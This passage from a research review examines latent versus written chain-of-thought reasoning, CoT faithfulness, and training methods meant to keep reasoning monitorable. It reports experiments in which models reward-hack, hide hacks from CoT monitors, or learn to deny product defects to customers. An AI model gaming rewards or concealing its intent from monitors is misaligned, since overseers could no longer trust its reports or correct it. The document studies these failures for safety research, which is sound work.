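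Bandwidth can also limit how complete an explanation is. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) derives an upper bound of *N* log₂|*V*| bits on what a reader could learn about a model's reasoning from *N* tokens of text, where |*V*| is the vocabulary size. A written trace may therefore have to omit some of the reasoning, which is different from fabricating it. According to the same paper, latent vectors may contain noise and spurious correlations.

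### Several options at once

When a model writes a word, it commits to that word. Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can instead represent several possible next steps, and that the model can drop the bad ones later. This resembles breadth-first search, in which a program explores all the short paths through a maze before any of the long ones.

They tested this on ProsQA, a set of problems in which the model has to find a path through a web of logical relationships. When GPT-2 wrote out its reasoning, it often cited relationships that weren't in the problem. It did this less when it took more of the steps as continuous thoughts. The researchers attribute the false steps to committing too early to a wrong path. GPT-2 had learned to write its reasoning by imitation, with no grader scoring its style, so these errors aren't evidence that graders cause fabrication.

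A model that reasons in text can also explore alternatives by going back when it notices a mistake, or by writing many solutions and comparing them. This takes more tokens, so the parallel search argument for latent reasoning is partly another argument about efficiency.

Hao et al. and Shen et al. also doubt that language is a good medium for reasoning. Both cite brain imaging studies in which language areas were largely inactive while people reasoned. Hao et al. add that most words in a written chain of reasoning only keep the text fluent, yet the model uses about as much computation on them as on the difficult ones.

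*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* compares models with people to argue both for and against latent reasoning. Albert Einstein reported thinking in images more than words, but most people can't help thinking in words and find it useful to write things down. Language models have a more specific reason to keep reasoning in language, because nearly all their training data is text and they have to produce text in the end. A model has to translate any unfamiliar concepts it thinks in, and it gains less from leaving words out if its concepts are already close to them.

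### Training on good answers without a grader

For tasks such as inventing a joke, the LessWrong post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* proposes training a latent reasoner on known good answers instead of a reward model's scores. For each question *x*, the model computes a chain of latent vectors **z**, and training makes the known answer *y* more probable:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\log\pi_\theta\big(y\mid x,\mathbf z_\theta(x)\big)$$

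Backpropagation runs from *y* through the whole chain. The people who write the good answers never look at the model's outputs, so even a model clever enough to fool them would have no chance to do so. The author agrees that vectors are harder to interpret than text but thinks this benefit deserves more attention.

Commenters replied that developers can pursue much the same objective with readable reasoning. The model writes a trace *c*, and its reward is the log-probability that it then gives to the known answer:

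$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{c\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

A policy gradient can train this without a reward model, and Tang and colleagues' JEPO method works similarly. The author replied that such a reward is sparse, with only one number per trace, so the model would probably need more examples. One commenter disagreed, arguing that backpropagation saves computing power but not necessarily examples.

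Another commenter pointed out that being easier to optimize doesn't make a model better aligned. If two methods pursue the same objective, any difference in alignment must come from which solutions each method tends to find, and the post gives no reason to think that backpropagation finds safer ones. The author replied that the text-based method need not produce less aligned models, but worried that developers would find it too inefficient and use reward models instead. The argument therefore depends mostly on how well text-based training works in practice.

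The author also raises a problem that undermines the post's own example. There are many good jokes, so if the model's latent reasoning develops one and the training example contains another, training penalizes the model for a good idea. To do well, the chain would have to prepare for every good joke at once. The method seems better suited to questions with a small range of good answers. The author also accepts that agents, which act over many steps and use tools, would still need reinforcement learning, and that this means using reward models for tasks without an exact check.

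Nor does the method prevent fabrication by imitation, if the good answers include polished explanations.

### Less spillover and shorter thoughts

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* predicts that readable reasoning will eventually fail in very large models. Developers will keep training the output, and because the same weights produce the reasoning, it will gradually turn into text that people can't interpret. If so, latent vectors should be compared with unreadable text rather than with clear English.

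The post argues that, besides suffering less spillover, vectors might then be easier to interpret, because one vector could hold a whole thought that would otherwise be spread over several tokens, all influencing one another. Researchers would need a tool to translate vectors into words, and the author hopes it would reveal more than a written chain of thought does.

The author thinks the main point is probably false and called the assumption about compression its weakest part. A vector that holds a whole thought may mix several ideas, which could make it harder to read. One reply questioned whether latent models compress whole thoughts into single vectors. Coconut's training supports that doubt, because Hao and colleagues don't reward a continuous thought for compressing the text it replaces. CODI does shorten the reasoning, but only by a few tokens per vector.

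The argument about spillover is more plausible, though nobody in the discussion measured the effect. Reducing spillover doesn't require vectors. The post suggests giving a model separate weights for thinking and for output, and developers could do that with readable reasoning too.

Another commenter estimated that 99% of a model's reasoning already happens between layers and never appears in the text, but still considered latent reasoning a step in the wrong direction. Writing at least forces a model to pass through some states that people can understand.

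### Avoiding fabricated text

Some writers cite unfaithful text as a reason to have models reason in vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that recent methods aim to avoid both the cost and the potential unfaithfulness of written reasoning, but it also observes that most of the literature emphasizes accuracy and efficiency. TechTalks' *Why LLMs should stop thinking out loud (and what comes after chain-of-thought)* opens with companies overspending on AI tokens, including a report that Uber used up its yearly AI budget in months. It only then turns to work by Kambhampati and colleagues on models that reach correct answers through flawed or fabricated steps.

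Among the builders of these systems, Zhu, Wang and colleagues come closest to treating fabrication as the main reason. They say that Ouro's reasoning shows more causal faithfulness, "rather than post-hoc rationalization", but they make this claim in the last of their four listed contributions. *The Latent Space* (2026), a more recent survey, calls written reasoning interpretable and objects mainly that it is redundant and must proceed one word at a time.

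| Work | Main reasons for latent reasoning | Place of unfaithful text |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues (Coconut) | Language is a poor medium; parallel search | Background, not a motive |
| Shen and colleagues (CODI) | Language is a poor medium; speed | Not among the opening reasons |
| Zhu, Wang and colleagues (Ouro) | More capability per parameter | Last of four contributions |
| Zhu, Peng and colleagues (survey) | Bandwidth | Not among the opening reasons |
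| *The Latent Space* (survey) | Redundancy and limits of language | Not part of the central motivation |
| *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* | Cost | Second, next to cost |
| TechTalks | Cost | Second |

None of these works calls avoiding fabrication the main reason for latent reasoning. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also leaves it out of its six arguments in favor, although that list is about whether companies will switch, not whether they should. A company might switch for speed even if its safety researchers cared most about fabrication.

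Avoiding fabricated explanations could be an important reason to prefer latent reasoning even if few people put it first, but it faces a strong objection. Removing the readable text removes any false explanation in it but doesn't improve the reasoning behind the answer. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes how a latent thought can lose part of the question, such as a condition, while the final answer still looks plausible. This can happen because the model receives the question along with the latent thought. Nobody can see the loss by looking at the latent vector, and it may show up only as a wrong answer.

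Latent reasoning may also be unfaithful. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) says that latent reasoning has no rationale to inspect, so researchers have to check whether changing or erasing the latent steps changes the answer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) raises the possibility that Coconut's latent tokens don't correspond to faithful reasoning. If they don't, a model that reasons in vectors could reach its answer by a shortcut and leave even less evidence of it than a model that reasons in text.

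*What is neuralese?* compares the choice between readable and latent reasoning to hiring someone for a high-stakes job. An interviewer can ask candidates to explain their reasoning, knowing that some will leave things out. Brain scans might one day reveal more, but nobody would give up interviews before the scans worked. The post argues that even then it would be better to use both.

### Does it matter that reasoning is already latent?

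Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should study reasoning mainly as a process in a model's hidden states. This might sound like an argument for removing the text. The position paper compares three hypotheses about where the work happens:

- H1: reasoning happens mainly in a sequence of hidden states, and the text reveals only part of it.
- H2: reasoning happens mainly through the written steps.
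- H0: most of the benefit comes from additional computation, whatever form it takes.

The hypotheses predict different results. If H2 is right, changing a written step should change the answer more reliably than changing a hidden state. If H0 is right, meaningless filler should work about as well as real reasoning when it gives the model the same amount of computation. On some tasks, it comes close. If H1 is right, hidden states should often contain the answer before the text does, and changing those states should affect the reasoning even when the text is missing or misleading.

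Wang finds the evidence strongest for H1 but describes it as a default working hypothesis, not a conclusion about every task. Many experiments change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation together, so they can't cleanly separate the effects of each. H1 would lose support if better-controlled experiments showed that editing the text had more effect than editing hidden states, or that extra computation alone produced the gains.

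The paper recommends studying hidden states and designing experiments that separate the three factors. It doesn't recommend removing the chain of thought, and H1 doesn't imply that developers should. Even if the text reveals only part of the reasoning, removing it leaves overseers with less information. Wang also accepts that written reasoning can be a necessary part of the computation on tasks that require explicit intermediate steps. The paper cites safety research suggesting that the text is most useful for monitoring on those tasks.

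To get from H1 to removing the text, one has to assume that a partial account is worse than none. This could be true if overseers trust the text and neglect other checks. Suppose the text reveals a fraction *r* of a model's misbehavior. Without text, other checks catch a fraction *q*. With text, overseers relax, and the other checks catch only a fraction *q′* of what the text doesn't reveal. Removing the text then helps only if

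$$r+(1-r)\,q'<q$$

As an invented example, if the text reveals 40% of misbehavior and other checks would catch 30% without it, keeping the text is better even if overseers abandon the other checks completely. If the text reveals only 10%, removing it is better once *q′*, the share the other checks catch when overseers relax, falls below about 22%. But overseers could instead keep the text and apply the other checks as carefully as before. The decision therefore depends on how often the text is informative and how people respond to it. Knowing what share of reasoning happens in hidden states doesn't tell us either of these things.

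### Keeping the text without grading it

Developers can remove the direct reward for a polished fabrication without replacing readable text with vectors. They can set the weight on how the text looks to zero, as in the worked example.

Spillover would remain, but developers could reduce it by using separate weights for the reasoning and the final explanation. *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* mentions one such proposal, "Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser". In this kind of design, one model (the "shoggoth") does the reasoning, and another (the "face") reads it and writes what the user sees. A third can paraphrase the reasoning before the face reads it, to disrupt any hidden code. If graders score only the face's text and developers use the scores to update only the face's weights, rewarding a pleasant style in the explanations doesn't directly change the reasoning.

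The reward for the shoggoth must then depend on whether the answer is right, not on how much the graders liked the face's explanation. Otherwise training would again favor reasoning that leads to persuasive explanations. The post also suggests separating only the last few layers. This would take fewer resources, but training on one task could still affect the other through the layers they share.

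The options differ in which causes of fabrication they remove from the reasoning itself:

| Cause of fabrication | Ungraded text | Ungraded text, separate writer | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a good-looking trace | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Spillover from graded explanations | Remains | Mostly removed | No text to affect, but the vectors may change |
| Imitation of polished solutions | Remains | Remains | No text, but training may still use such solutions |
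| Leftover text that no longer affects the answer | Remains | Remains | Removed |

In all three cases, a grader can still reward a polished but false final explanation, though only the two text options leave a readable trace to check it against.

If graders are the problem, developers can address most of it and still keep the reasoning readable, as long as they actually keep the graders from seeing it. *AI 2027* also suggests that training a model's English reasoning to look nice could lead to much the same loss of oversight as neuralese, which is another reason not to grade it. Latent reasoning has a distinct advantage only over text that is misleading for other reasons, such as imitation or steps that the model no longer uses. The strongest remaining arguments for it are the ones its builders usually put first: fewer steps, more information per step and the chance to explore several paths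 at once.

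## Training experiments that put pressure on visible reasoning

There is evidence that letting a grader see a model's chain of thought (CoT) during training can make the model less open about what it is doing. But the effect depends heavily on what the grader rewards, and several recent rewards applied to the CoT have made it a better guide to the answer.

### A grader that could see the model's thoughts

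Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the grader had access to the model's thoughts. The researchers looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that solution features suggesting reward hacking rose by a relative 26% during training, while hacking-related words fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

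Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, so that every 100 hacks at the start of training became 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would fall from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only the mentioned hacks would think hacking had fallen by about 10%, even though it had risen by 26%.

The 61% fall in hacking-related words is much larger than that tenth. The model may have mentioned its hacks more briefly, or used these words less when it wasn't hacking. The share of unmentioned hacks is probably the better measure, although it depends on the researchers correctly identifying those hacks.

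In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that grading the thoughts caused the fall in mentions. It is weaker evidence that grading them caused the 26% rise in reward hacking, because hacking can increase in any run with exploitable scoring.

One small run can show that the effect happens, but not how large it usually is, because runs with identical settings can differ a lot. In a programming experiment from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the share of hacks that a monitor caught had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points across five such runs. If Google repeated its run, the final share of unmentioned hacks could plausibly be well above or below 36.4%.

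The result supports the claim that graders can make reasoning less informative. It is weaker evidence that they cause fabricated explanations, because a trace can omit a hack without giving a false explanation. The comparison run suggests that hiding the reasoning from the grader is enough to prevent the effect.

OpenAI had reported a similar problem in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* found that penalizing bad thoughts helped at first, but too much of this training produced agents that still hacked and hid their intent. However, *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier results as inconsistent, since the CoT stayed legible in some settings despite the pressure.

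### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an extra training stage in which no grader reads the CoT. The model makes *n* attempts at a prompt *x*, each with a trace *c* and an output *a*. The reward compares how probable the model finds each output after its own trace with how probable it finds the same output, on average, after all *n* traces:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|a_i|}\left[\log\pi(a_i\mid x,c_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid x,c_k)\right]$$

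Here |*a_i*| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are two attempts, and the first output has a 90% probability after its own trace but 10% after the other attempt's trace. The average is 50%, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the output has a 90% probability after either trace, the reward is zero. A leftover like the warranty note, which no longer affects the decision, would therefore add nothing to the reward.

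Averaged over many attempts, this reward estimates the mutual information between the trace and the output, which is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. Training ignores differences among the most informative quarter of traces, so it concentrates on the ones that reveal least.

High mutual information doesn't guarantee that a trace is true. If a model with two strategies always described the one it wasn't using, its traces would predict its outputs perfectly and still mislead people. The researchers therefore limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given prompt and trace. This discourages the model from giving familiar words a new private meaning.

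The first experiments tried to repair models whose traces had become less informative. One test began by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write shorter chains of thought. A judge model rated the chains of thought for coverage and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the shortening reduced the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. Repair training then raised it to 3.66 and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the repair training recovered only 24% of the lost score.

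Accuracy rose from the shortened model's 44.3% to 46.6% on GPQA-Diamond and from 58.8% to 64.2% on AIME, but stayed below the original model's on both. This test is not strong evidence for the new objective, because a reward for longer CoTs scored slightly better on the judge's scale, at 3.70. That reward did use more tokens, about 750 per trace compared with 515 for the new objective.

A programming experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass visible tests while avoiding detection by a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor. They chose a version that hacked often and rarely revealed it, then applied the new training. They used hidden tests to check which programs worked.

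| Training | Programs that hack | Programs that work | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Mutual information without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer CoTs | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

After training with the full method, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. But because hacks had become much rarer, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Rewarding length produced CoTs about as long but helped the monitor far less, so the extra text doesn't explain the gain.

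Most of the improvement came from the model changing what it did rather than describing the same hacks more frankly. When the starting model was given the trained model's traces, 47.6% of its programs worked, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The starting model could already turn good reasoning into working code but rarely wrote that reasoning itself.

The share of traces whose strategy matched the program also rose, from 6.8% to 78.6%, as judged by another model. The monitor caught 65 of 88 hacks when the trace and program matched, but only 6 of 56 when they didn't.

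Another test used a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers. The training being tested reduced false denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and the share of these denials that a monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately damaged. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests and had monitors predict from part of the CoT whether the response would be safe. One monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points, even though the CoTs became shorter.

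On these requests, however, cutting the trace short didn't affect the safety of the response any more than it had before training. The traces had become better evidence of what the model would do, but they didn't influence its behavior more. The improvement seems to come partly from fewer misleading plans. On one set, 68.8% of the partial traces that preceded a safe answer expressed a plan to comply with the harmful request before training, compared with 23.6% afterward.

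The original, unshortened GPT-OSS-120B lost little accuracy. Depending on how tight the limit was, its GPQA-Diamond score went from 50.4% to 50.8% or 49.6%, and its AIME score rose from 77.9% to 78.3% or 80.8%.

### Rewarding a trace that other models can follow

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a model when other models can continue its reasoning to the same answer. In their method, REMUL, a "speaker" writes a trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and give each part to three "listener" models, which finish the reasoning without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker gets one point for each match:

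$$r_{\text{match}}=\sum_{L}\;\sum_{p\in\{25\%,\,50\%,\,75\%\}}\mathbb 1\big[\text{answer of listener } L \text{ from part } p=\text{speaker's answer}\big]$$

The maximum reward is nine points. A wrong answer can also earn nine if the trace leads every listener to the same mistake, so this reward alone gives no incentive to be right. The researchers therefore fine-tune the speaker on correct answers in a separate step, computing the training loss only on the answer tokens, not the trace.

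They trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other benchmarks. One measure of faithfulness uses hints. When a suggestion in the prompt makes the model change its answer, the researchers check whether the model cites the suggestion. They also cut traces short or insert mistakes into them, and measure how much the answers suffer. A higher score on these two tests means that the model relies more on its trace. The averages for Qwen3-14B are:

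| Training | Accuracy | Cites the hint | Reliance: cut short | Reliance: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener matches only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL (two separate steps) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Citing the hint | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 | 0.67 |

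Training only on listener matches reduced accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while REMUL raised it by 1.8. REMUL was about one point less accurate than training for correct answers alone, but its reasoning was more faithful on all three measures. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern, gaining 1.5 points in accuracy and 2.5 in citing hints. Combining both goals in one reward worked poorly, apparently because the two signals interfered.

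The gains are modest, and some of the tests are small. One benchmark has only 120 questions, so its two-point rise in accuracy amounts to two or three more correct answers. The benefit also depended on using several different listeners. With one randomly chosen listener at a time, accuracy fell below the untrained model's on the two benchmarks tested this way.

The last row of the table matters most for the argument about fabrication. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded the model directly for citing hints, it cited them much more often. But it relied less on its reasoning by both other measures, and its accuracy fell by almost five points. The citation check only looks for certain words, so rewarding a model for passing it can teach the model to produce one sign of faithfulness without becoming more faithful in general.

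REMUL also made the reasoning more linear. Phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on", which often signal a change of direction, became less frequent on all four benchmarks. Sivakumaran and colleagues count this as an improvement because too much backtracking makes a trace hard to follow. But an accurate record of a difficult search may contain many false starts, so rewarding traces that others can follow may also favor traces that leave them out.

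### Rewarding claims that a program can check

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward a model for true statements in its reasoning trace. They call this verifiable process supervision and test it mainly on chess, where a strong engine can check the model's claims about a position.

They first fine-tune a model on 10,000 synthetic traces that follow a fixed format. Each trace considers three moves and states, for example, whether a move captures a piece and how likely it is to win. In reinforcement learning, a program extracts these claims and compares them with the rules and the engine's analysis. The reward has the same general form as one that grades how a trace looks, but the score for looks gives way to a score for truth:

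$$R=R_{\text{format}}+R_{\text{accuracy}}+\lambda\sum_{k}w_k r_k$$

Here *r_k* is a score from 0 to 1 for claims of type *k*. The weights *w_k* add up to 1 and shift during training toward the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues compare this with training that rewards only the chosen move. They also repeat the experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where a program checks the arithmetic in each step. Each cell in the next table shows accuracy first, then how often the answer is consistent with the model's own trace. In chess, for instance, the answer is consistent if the model chooses the move with the highest chance of winning listed in its trace.

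| Task and model | Fine-tuning only | Then outcome reward | Then verified claims as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | 21.2% / 96.1% | 53.4% / 72.1% | 53.6% / 97.8% |
| Chess, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.5% / 97.8% | 54.1% / 31.2% | 54.5% / 98.5% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | 44.6% / 82.1% | 76.0% / 62.1% | 76.3% / 88.9% |

Outcome rewards made all three models much more accurate but much less consistent. After this training, the DeepSeek model chose a move that contradicted its own analysis almost 70% of the time. Adding the reward for true claims restored consistency without reducing accuracy. It also made the traces more correct. On GSM8K, 90.5% of arithmetic steps were correct, compared with 65.8% after outcome rewards alone.

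These results complicate the claim that grading causes misleading reasoning. The traces became inconsistent when nobody graded them, and a grader that checked facts improved them. Possibly the models didn't need the text to reach their answers, as in the warranty example, so its claims could become less accurate without reducing the reward.

Outcome rewards don't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that they can make reasoning more monitorable without rewarding monitorability, though training on very hard tasks produced almost no gain. The paper suggests that models settle into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. It also finds that when monitorability is higher, models often attend less to their reasoning while producing the answer, so a trace can become easier to monitor without becoming more important to the answer.

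Verified claims may also be unfaithful, since a model can write a correct analysis of a move it chose some other way. Kim and colleagues measure whether the analysis is correct and whether the move fits it, but not whether changing the analysis would change the move.

The method also needs a source of truth that is easy to consult. A chess engine can estimate the chance of winning from any position, but no comparable program can check most steps in a new scientific argument.

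### Whether the better rewards can also be gamed

Rewards based on mutual information or listener matches depend on what a model does after reading the trace, unlike a score for how the trace looks, so a derivation that doesn't affect that model's answer should earn little. The experiments suggest that this difference matters in practice, but none of the better rewards measures faithfulness directly.

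For example, suppose a model chooses answer B for a bad reason and then writes a persuasive argument for B. Listeners who read it will probably choose B too, so the trace can earn a high reward without revealing the bad reason. Mutual information has the same weakness if the model's other attempts lead to different answers, because it rewards a trace for being connected to the output. This rules out irrelevant text but not false explanations.

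Rewarding mutual information can also fail to encourage honesty about a shared cause. If a hint in the prompt leads the model to the same answer on every attempt, that answer is equally likely after any of the traces, so the reward is about zero whether or not the trace mentions the hint.

A model could cheat more easily by copying the answer into the trace. After mutual-information training, copied text appeared in 34.7% of the programming traces, though this varied widely between runs. The copying explains little of the improvement. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that deleting the copied text only lowered the monitor's detection rate from 37.4% to 35.6%. In traces without any copied text, the rate was 27.3%, compared with 1.4% for the starting model.

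They also tested how much a model could gain by copying the answer into its trace. On 50 science questions, replacing the whole trace with the answer raised the mutual-information score by less than 3%. Keeping the reasoning and adding the answer at the end scored slightly higher. An ideal model would need only the answer to calculate the reward, but the model used here seems to benefit from ordinary reasoning too. At least for this model, there was little incentive to replace reasoning with a copy of the answer.

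Without the limit on how outputs follow traces, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 27.4% instead of 46.6%, and the average trace grew from 515 to 1,931 tokens. In the programming test, the monitor caught more hacks without the limit, so a developer who looked only at the detection rate would have chosen the worse model. The monitor also raised five times as many false alarms, and fewer than half as many programs worked.

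Rewards for length were easier to game. After 50 steps of this training, 179 of 800 attempts in the customer-support test failed to finish, and another 37 used more than 5,000 tokens of reasoning. In the programming test, the model padded its traces by copying its program into them. This gave the monitor direct access to the code and accounted for almost all of the hacks the monitor caught in a longer run.

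REMUL might encourage a similar shortcut, but there is little sign that this drove the gains. If a speaker stated its answer in the first quarter of the trace, the listeners could repeat it, and the model would then need less of its trace to reach the answer. In the test that cuts traces short, the model needed more of its trace on three of the four benchmarks and only slightly less on the other.

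In the chess experiment, verifying the Qwen model's claims didn't lead it to make fewer claims or stick to easy ones, which is a risk with this method. The model considered almost three different moves per position, compared with 2.2 after fine-tuning and 1.65 after outcome rewards alone. The fixed format probably helped, since it specified which claims the model had to make.

Training a model to write informative traces also risks teaching it to control what they reveal. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses such control as one of its two imperfect proxies for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested it by asking models to follow instructions about how to write their CoTs. After adjusting for length, the shortened model complied 6.1% of the time before the new training and 6.0% or 7.0% afterward, depending on the settings.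 The paper found no meaningful change, but it remains unclear how well the gains in monitorability would survive further training or a model that adapts to evade its monitor.

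## How far the visible reasoning of trained models matches their computation

Training experiments show how a reward can change a chain of thought (CoT), but not how often the CoTs of finished models misrepresent the computation behind an answer. Researchers first studied this by adding something to the prompt that would sway the answer and checking whether the CoT mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options so that the right answer always had the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and gave detailed reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues published their tampering tests also in 2023.

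The visible reasoning of later models discloses more of what influences their answers, but far from all of it. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which the prompt contained an answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In another test, R1's reasoning mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictory yes-or-no answers to ordinary questions, in prompts with no planted hint or bias.

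Tests like these can show that a CoT omitted something, but not when the model settled on its answer. Several 2026 studies look for that moment in the model's activations.

### Predicting the answer partway through

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. They stopped each CoT at many points and tried to predict the model's eventual choice in three ways:

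- A probe, which is a small classifier, predicts the choice from the model's activations. It pools the activations of all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. Simpler probes that saw only one token did little better than chance.
- In forced answering, an added prompt makes the model choose immediately. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the four options.
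- A monitor model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the text. It names the option that the model seems to have settled on, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't reveal one.

If the probe can predict the answer well before the monitor can, the model has information about its answer that it hasn't written down. Boppana and colleagues call a CoT performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. To measure this, they compare how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise during the CoT. A difference near zero means that the text reveals the answer at about the pace the model works it out.

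| Model and benchmark | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 was over 90% confident in one option before it wrote anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while its confidence stayed the same. On the science questions, R1's text and internal confidence developed together. GPT-OSS-120B's gap was also smaller on science than on recall, but at 0.227 it wasn't close to zero, so only R1 showed a clear contrast between the two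 kinds of question.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe could predict answers earlier for larger R1 models than for smaller ones, probably because the larger models have learned more. Whether a question is easy therefore depends on the model, and a stronger model might reach its answers to many of these science questions before it starts to write.

The researchers also had the monitor label places where the text backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden realization. If these were only for show, they should be about as common in responses where the model is certain throughout as in other responses. The probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout 215 of 522 R1 responses to MMLU-Redux questions. Such changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the rest, which is decent evidence that they often reflect real uncertainty. But a difference of about two to one is too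 small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

A particular change of mind in the text is harder to match to a particular shift in belief. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in other stretches of text. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the written change seemed to come first, as one might expect if writing the thought helped to change the answer. The results also varied a lot with the length of the window, so Boppana and colleagues draw no general conclusion about which comes first.

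The researchers also used the probe to stop R1's reasoning early. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 80% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond kept the same share of accuracy and saved 40% of the tokens according to the detailed results, or 30% according to the abstract. The omitted text had provided the remaining 3% of the accuracy. Some of the reasoning that looks performative may be checking that seldom changes the answer.

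### Answers that precede the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to predict answers before the model had written a single word of reasoning. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, trained to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. At the last token before the CoT, the researchers averaged the activations **x** for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

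$$\mathbf w=\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{yes}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in the direction of **w**. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the five models. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Accuracy gained by writing a CoT | AUC before the CoT |
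|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging social behavior | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that answers are less predictable on tasks where the CoT is more useful. Logical deduction fits this pattern well, but the sports questions fit it less well, because the CoT helped almost as much there even though the answers were fairly predictable in advance. Gemma 2 9B's sports answers could be predicted from its activations before the CoT with an AUC of 0.956, yet when the researchers replaced the CoT with an ellipsis, the model changed 52% of the answers it had previously got right. An early signal in the activations therefore doesn't show that the model could do without the text.

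Removing the chain of thought (CoT) changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a CoT that argued for the wrong answer had more effect, and on the anachronisms task this changed more than half of every model's answers. These models seem to have had an answer before the CoT began, but the CoT could still change it.

To test whether the signal affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of **w** to the activations while the model was writing:

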